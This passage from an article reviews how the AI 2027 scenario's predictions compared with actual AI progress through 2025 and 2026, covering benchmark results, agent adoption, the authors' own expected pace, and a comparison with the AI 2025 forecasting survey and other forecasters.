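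He also argued that delays add up because each step in the scenario depends on the one before, so if great research agents came late, everything after them would too. This is a good reason to doubt a long chain of events. But later steps can go faster than predicted, as they did on OSWorld, where the 65% score came late and the 80% score came on time.

### The authors as their own judges

The authors had an obvious interest in a good grade, but where they had a choice of numbers, they often took the less flattering one. They averaged by category, which lowered the overall result. They also started SWE-bench Verified at 72%, reported the error in their graph, and counted AI's effect on research in a way they later called harsh.

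The AI Futures Project's verdicts on the descriptive claims are harder to check. It rated the passage on personal assistants as seemingly correct because the launch page for ChatGPT agent showed the agent booking a trip on Expedia, a task much like ordering a burrito on DoorDash. It agreed that such agents had struggled to find users but gave no number.

An outside review, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (April 2026), similarly concluded that the scenario's predictions about agents had held up well, with a "lackluster" commercial rollout and enormous gains in research and coding. It noted that the agentic browsers from Perplexity and OpenAI had struggled and that Instant Checkout had produced disappointing results for Walmart.

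Walmart did better with Sparky, a chatbot in its own app. About half of the app's users had tried it, and their orders were 35% larger on average than those of other users. Observer concluded that agents succeed inside services people already trust. The larger orders are weak support for this, because people with more to buy may be more likely to ask for help. But the number of people who tried Sparky suggests that unreliability was not the only thing keeping people from using outside agents. Customers may also have preferred not to switch to a new product.

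Neither review could apply a fixed standard, because AI 2027 never defined "unreliable" or "widespread". This hardly matters for 2025, because fewer than a million weekly users is not widespread use by any ordinary definition, and agents that could complete only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects were clearly unreliable.

The missing definitions matter more for the claim that Agent-1 would be "more capable and reliable" in 2026. Agents improved a great deal if "reliable" means completing more tasks on average, but Rabanser and colleagues found only a small improvement in agents' ability to repeat a success on the same task. Someone could therefore judge the prediction right or wrong by choosing the definition.

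### Did the authors expect this pace themselves?

AI 2027 described faster progress than some of its authors thought likely. One of them wrote, in a comment on *my ai predictions for 2027*, that it had been roughly his "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction at the time". This means he had thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower, so he expected a multiplier below 1.

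Lifland's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was at one point around 2031, according to Epoch AI. If the scenario reaches that level in late 2027, stretching it evenly to 2031 means progress at about 40% of the scenario's pace. Progress at 65% of that pace would therefore be faster than Lifland's median forecast implied.

Critics can fairly complain that this makes the scenario hard to refute. If events keep up with it, the authors look prescient, and if events fall behind, they can say they expected that. The front page of *AI 2027* at first did little to prevent misunderstanding, because it described the scenario as the authors' "best guess" and explained only in a footnote that their median forecasts were somewhat later. They moved the explanation into the main text only in November 2025. Saying that they expected slower progress is also a weaker defence of the claims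 about 2025 and 2026, which they considered better grounded.

### How did other forecasters do?

The best comparison is the AI 2025 survey, in which 421 people forecast AI progress up to the end of 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most participants through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The participants were not typical of the public. Nearly three quarters had worked in or studied AI, most of them for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

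| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

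The survey's forecast for OSWorld was too low, and AI 2027 predicted 65% too early. For a direct comparison, a straight line between AI 2027's forecasts of 65% at the end of August 2025 and 80% at the end of April 2026 gives 72.6% on 31 December. This matches the official result, but that result allowed ten attempts per task. The best score with a single attempt was 66.0%, which makes the survey 6 points too low and AI 2027 nearly 7 points too high. AI 2027 also had an advantage because its authors already knew Operator's score of 38%, while the survey gave participants a starting figure of 24.5%.

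Participants with high forecasts for OSWorld saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve with enough time and effort. Those with low forecasts thought that models would have trouble interpreting images of the screen. Epoch AI considers this worry exaggerated, because an agent can do much of the test without using the graphical interface. Participants were about as unsure as they should have been, since 86% of those who gave an 80% confidence range included the result in it.

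Coding scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than the survey participants or AI 2027 predicted, while revenue grew much faster than the participants expected. Only 58% of the participants' 80% confidence ranges for revenue included the true figure. AI 2027's revenue forecast was close, although it was for a single company.

The survey had no question about how many people would use personal agents, so it can't show whether AI 2027 predicted their use better than most forecasters did. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the test results about as accurately as those who expected them later.

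AI 2027 looks better when compared with other forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI researchers and Todd himself had also been too cautious. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. AI 2027 was also too optimistic, but at 0.7 to 0.9 times its predicted pace, the progress it expected in six months would take roughly seven to nine.

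At least one early reader had expected an error of about this size. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, predicted that events would go "slightly slower, but not by much", mainly because developers would run into more bottlenecks.
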